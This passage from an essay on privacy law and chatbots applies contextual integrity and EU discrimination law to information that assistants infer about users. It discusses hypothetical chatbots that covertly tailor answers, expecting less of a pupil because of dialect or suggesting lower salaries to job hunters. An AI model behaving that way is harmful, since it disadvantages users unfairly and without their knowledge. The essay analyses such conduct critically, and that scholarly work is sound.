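A third approach treats privacy as the appropriate flow of information. *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) describes a flow by five parameters: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type it is, and on what terms it passes. A practice respects privacy if the flow follows the legitimate norms of its social setting, such as medicine, education or friendship. In outline, *Privacy in Context / Interactive Glossary* (Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider) recommends identifying the setting, describing the flow, finding the relevant norms and comparing the flow with those norms.

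The nurse tells the assistant her job to get a suitable answer, and the assistant uses it for that. If the company told an advertiser her job, the recipient and the terms would change, and the flow might become inappropriate even though the information was the same. This fits the discomfort with advertisers that Monteiro and colleagues found among ChatGPT users.

Nissenbaum also considers information that a company derives from other information, as when the American retailer Target analysed purchases to identify pregnant customers. Target could legitimately know what its customers had bought. In Nissenbaum's view, this did not automatically entitle it to know who was pregnant, because people have different expectations about toiletries and pregnancy. A company cannot simply apply the rules for the original data to what it infers from them. EU case law on indirectly revealed sensitive data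 leads to a similar result for health information.

The dialect case fits the five parameters less well. The user sends a message to the company, the company's software answers it, and no one else receives anything. The use has changed, because the user wrote the message to ask a question and the model treats it as evidence of their schooling. Nissenbaum's collaborator Anupam Datta has urged adding a parameter for use, and Nissenbaum is increasingly persuaded that the theory may need one.

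Even then, someone would have to identify the norms. Nissenbaum favors established norms by default, but lets new practices replace them if they better serve people's interests, ethical and political values, and the purposes of the setting. Teachers adapt to their pupils, so a homework assistant that gives extra help after several mistakes with fractions may serve the purposes of education, while one that expects less of a pupil because of their dialect probably does not. A general chatbot is harder to judge because the same conversation can move from homework to a medical symptom to a dispute with a landlord, and there are few settled norms for an assistant that covers all of these.

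Wachter and Mittelstadt criticise the use of people's expectations as a legal standard, warning that a practice does not become justifiable just because it has become normal. This is a serious concern with chatbots, because users may get used to hidden tailoring before anyone has debated it. Contextual integrity has also been criticised, for example in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, which begins with a definition of a Trojan horse.

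### Unequal treatment without profiling

A system can treat people differently without building a description of them. Nissenbaum points out that machine learning can group people by their learned vulnerabilities and target them without using any concept a human would recognise. Wachter and Mittelstadt cite a shopping cart that suggests products based on its contents and how fast the customer pushes it. The cart works without the customer's identity. If nobody can identify the customer, there are no personal data and therefore no profiling, yet older customers who walk slowly might consistently see different offers.

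A chatbot that suggests lower salaries to anyone who has mentioned job hunting could similarly disadvantage younger users without estimating their age. Discrimination law is better suited to this problem. EU law prohibits indirect discrimination, in which an apparently neutral practice puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without an objective justification. Claimants don't have to show that the system inferred their membership in the group or that the company meant to treat them differently. Paired prompts and comparisons between group averages provide the evidence needed for such a claim, even though they reveal little about whether the system inferred a trait.

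This protection has gaps. EU law covers ethnic discrimination in access to goods and services, but it covers age discrimination mainly at work. A young employee might be able to challenge a biased tool that sets pay, but a young person who gets poor salary advice from a general chatbot might have no claim. Dialect is not itself a protected characteristic, though giving worse answers to speakers of a dialect could be indirect ethnic discrimination if most of them belong to an ethnic minority. Speakers of a rural dialect probably could not make that claim.

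Legality also does not settle whether the tailoring is acceptable. Jin and colleagues ask three moral questions about implicit personalization: whether it complies with privacy and anti-discrimination rules, whether it does more good than harm, and whether properly informed people would accept it after a public discussion.

Discrimination law also does little for someone a model misjudges individually. If an assistant wrongly treats an engineer as unable to follow technical explanations, and the mistake is not part of a pattern affecting a protected group, the engineer has to rely on data protection law, where it matters a good deal whether the assistant has profiled them.
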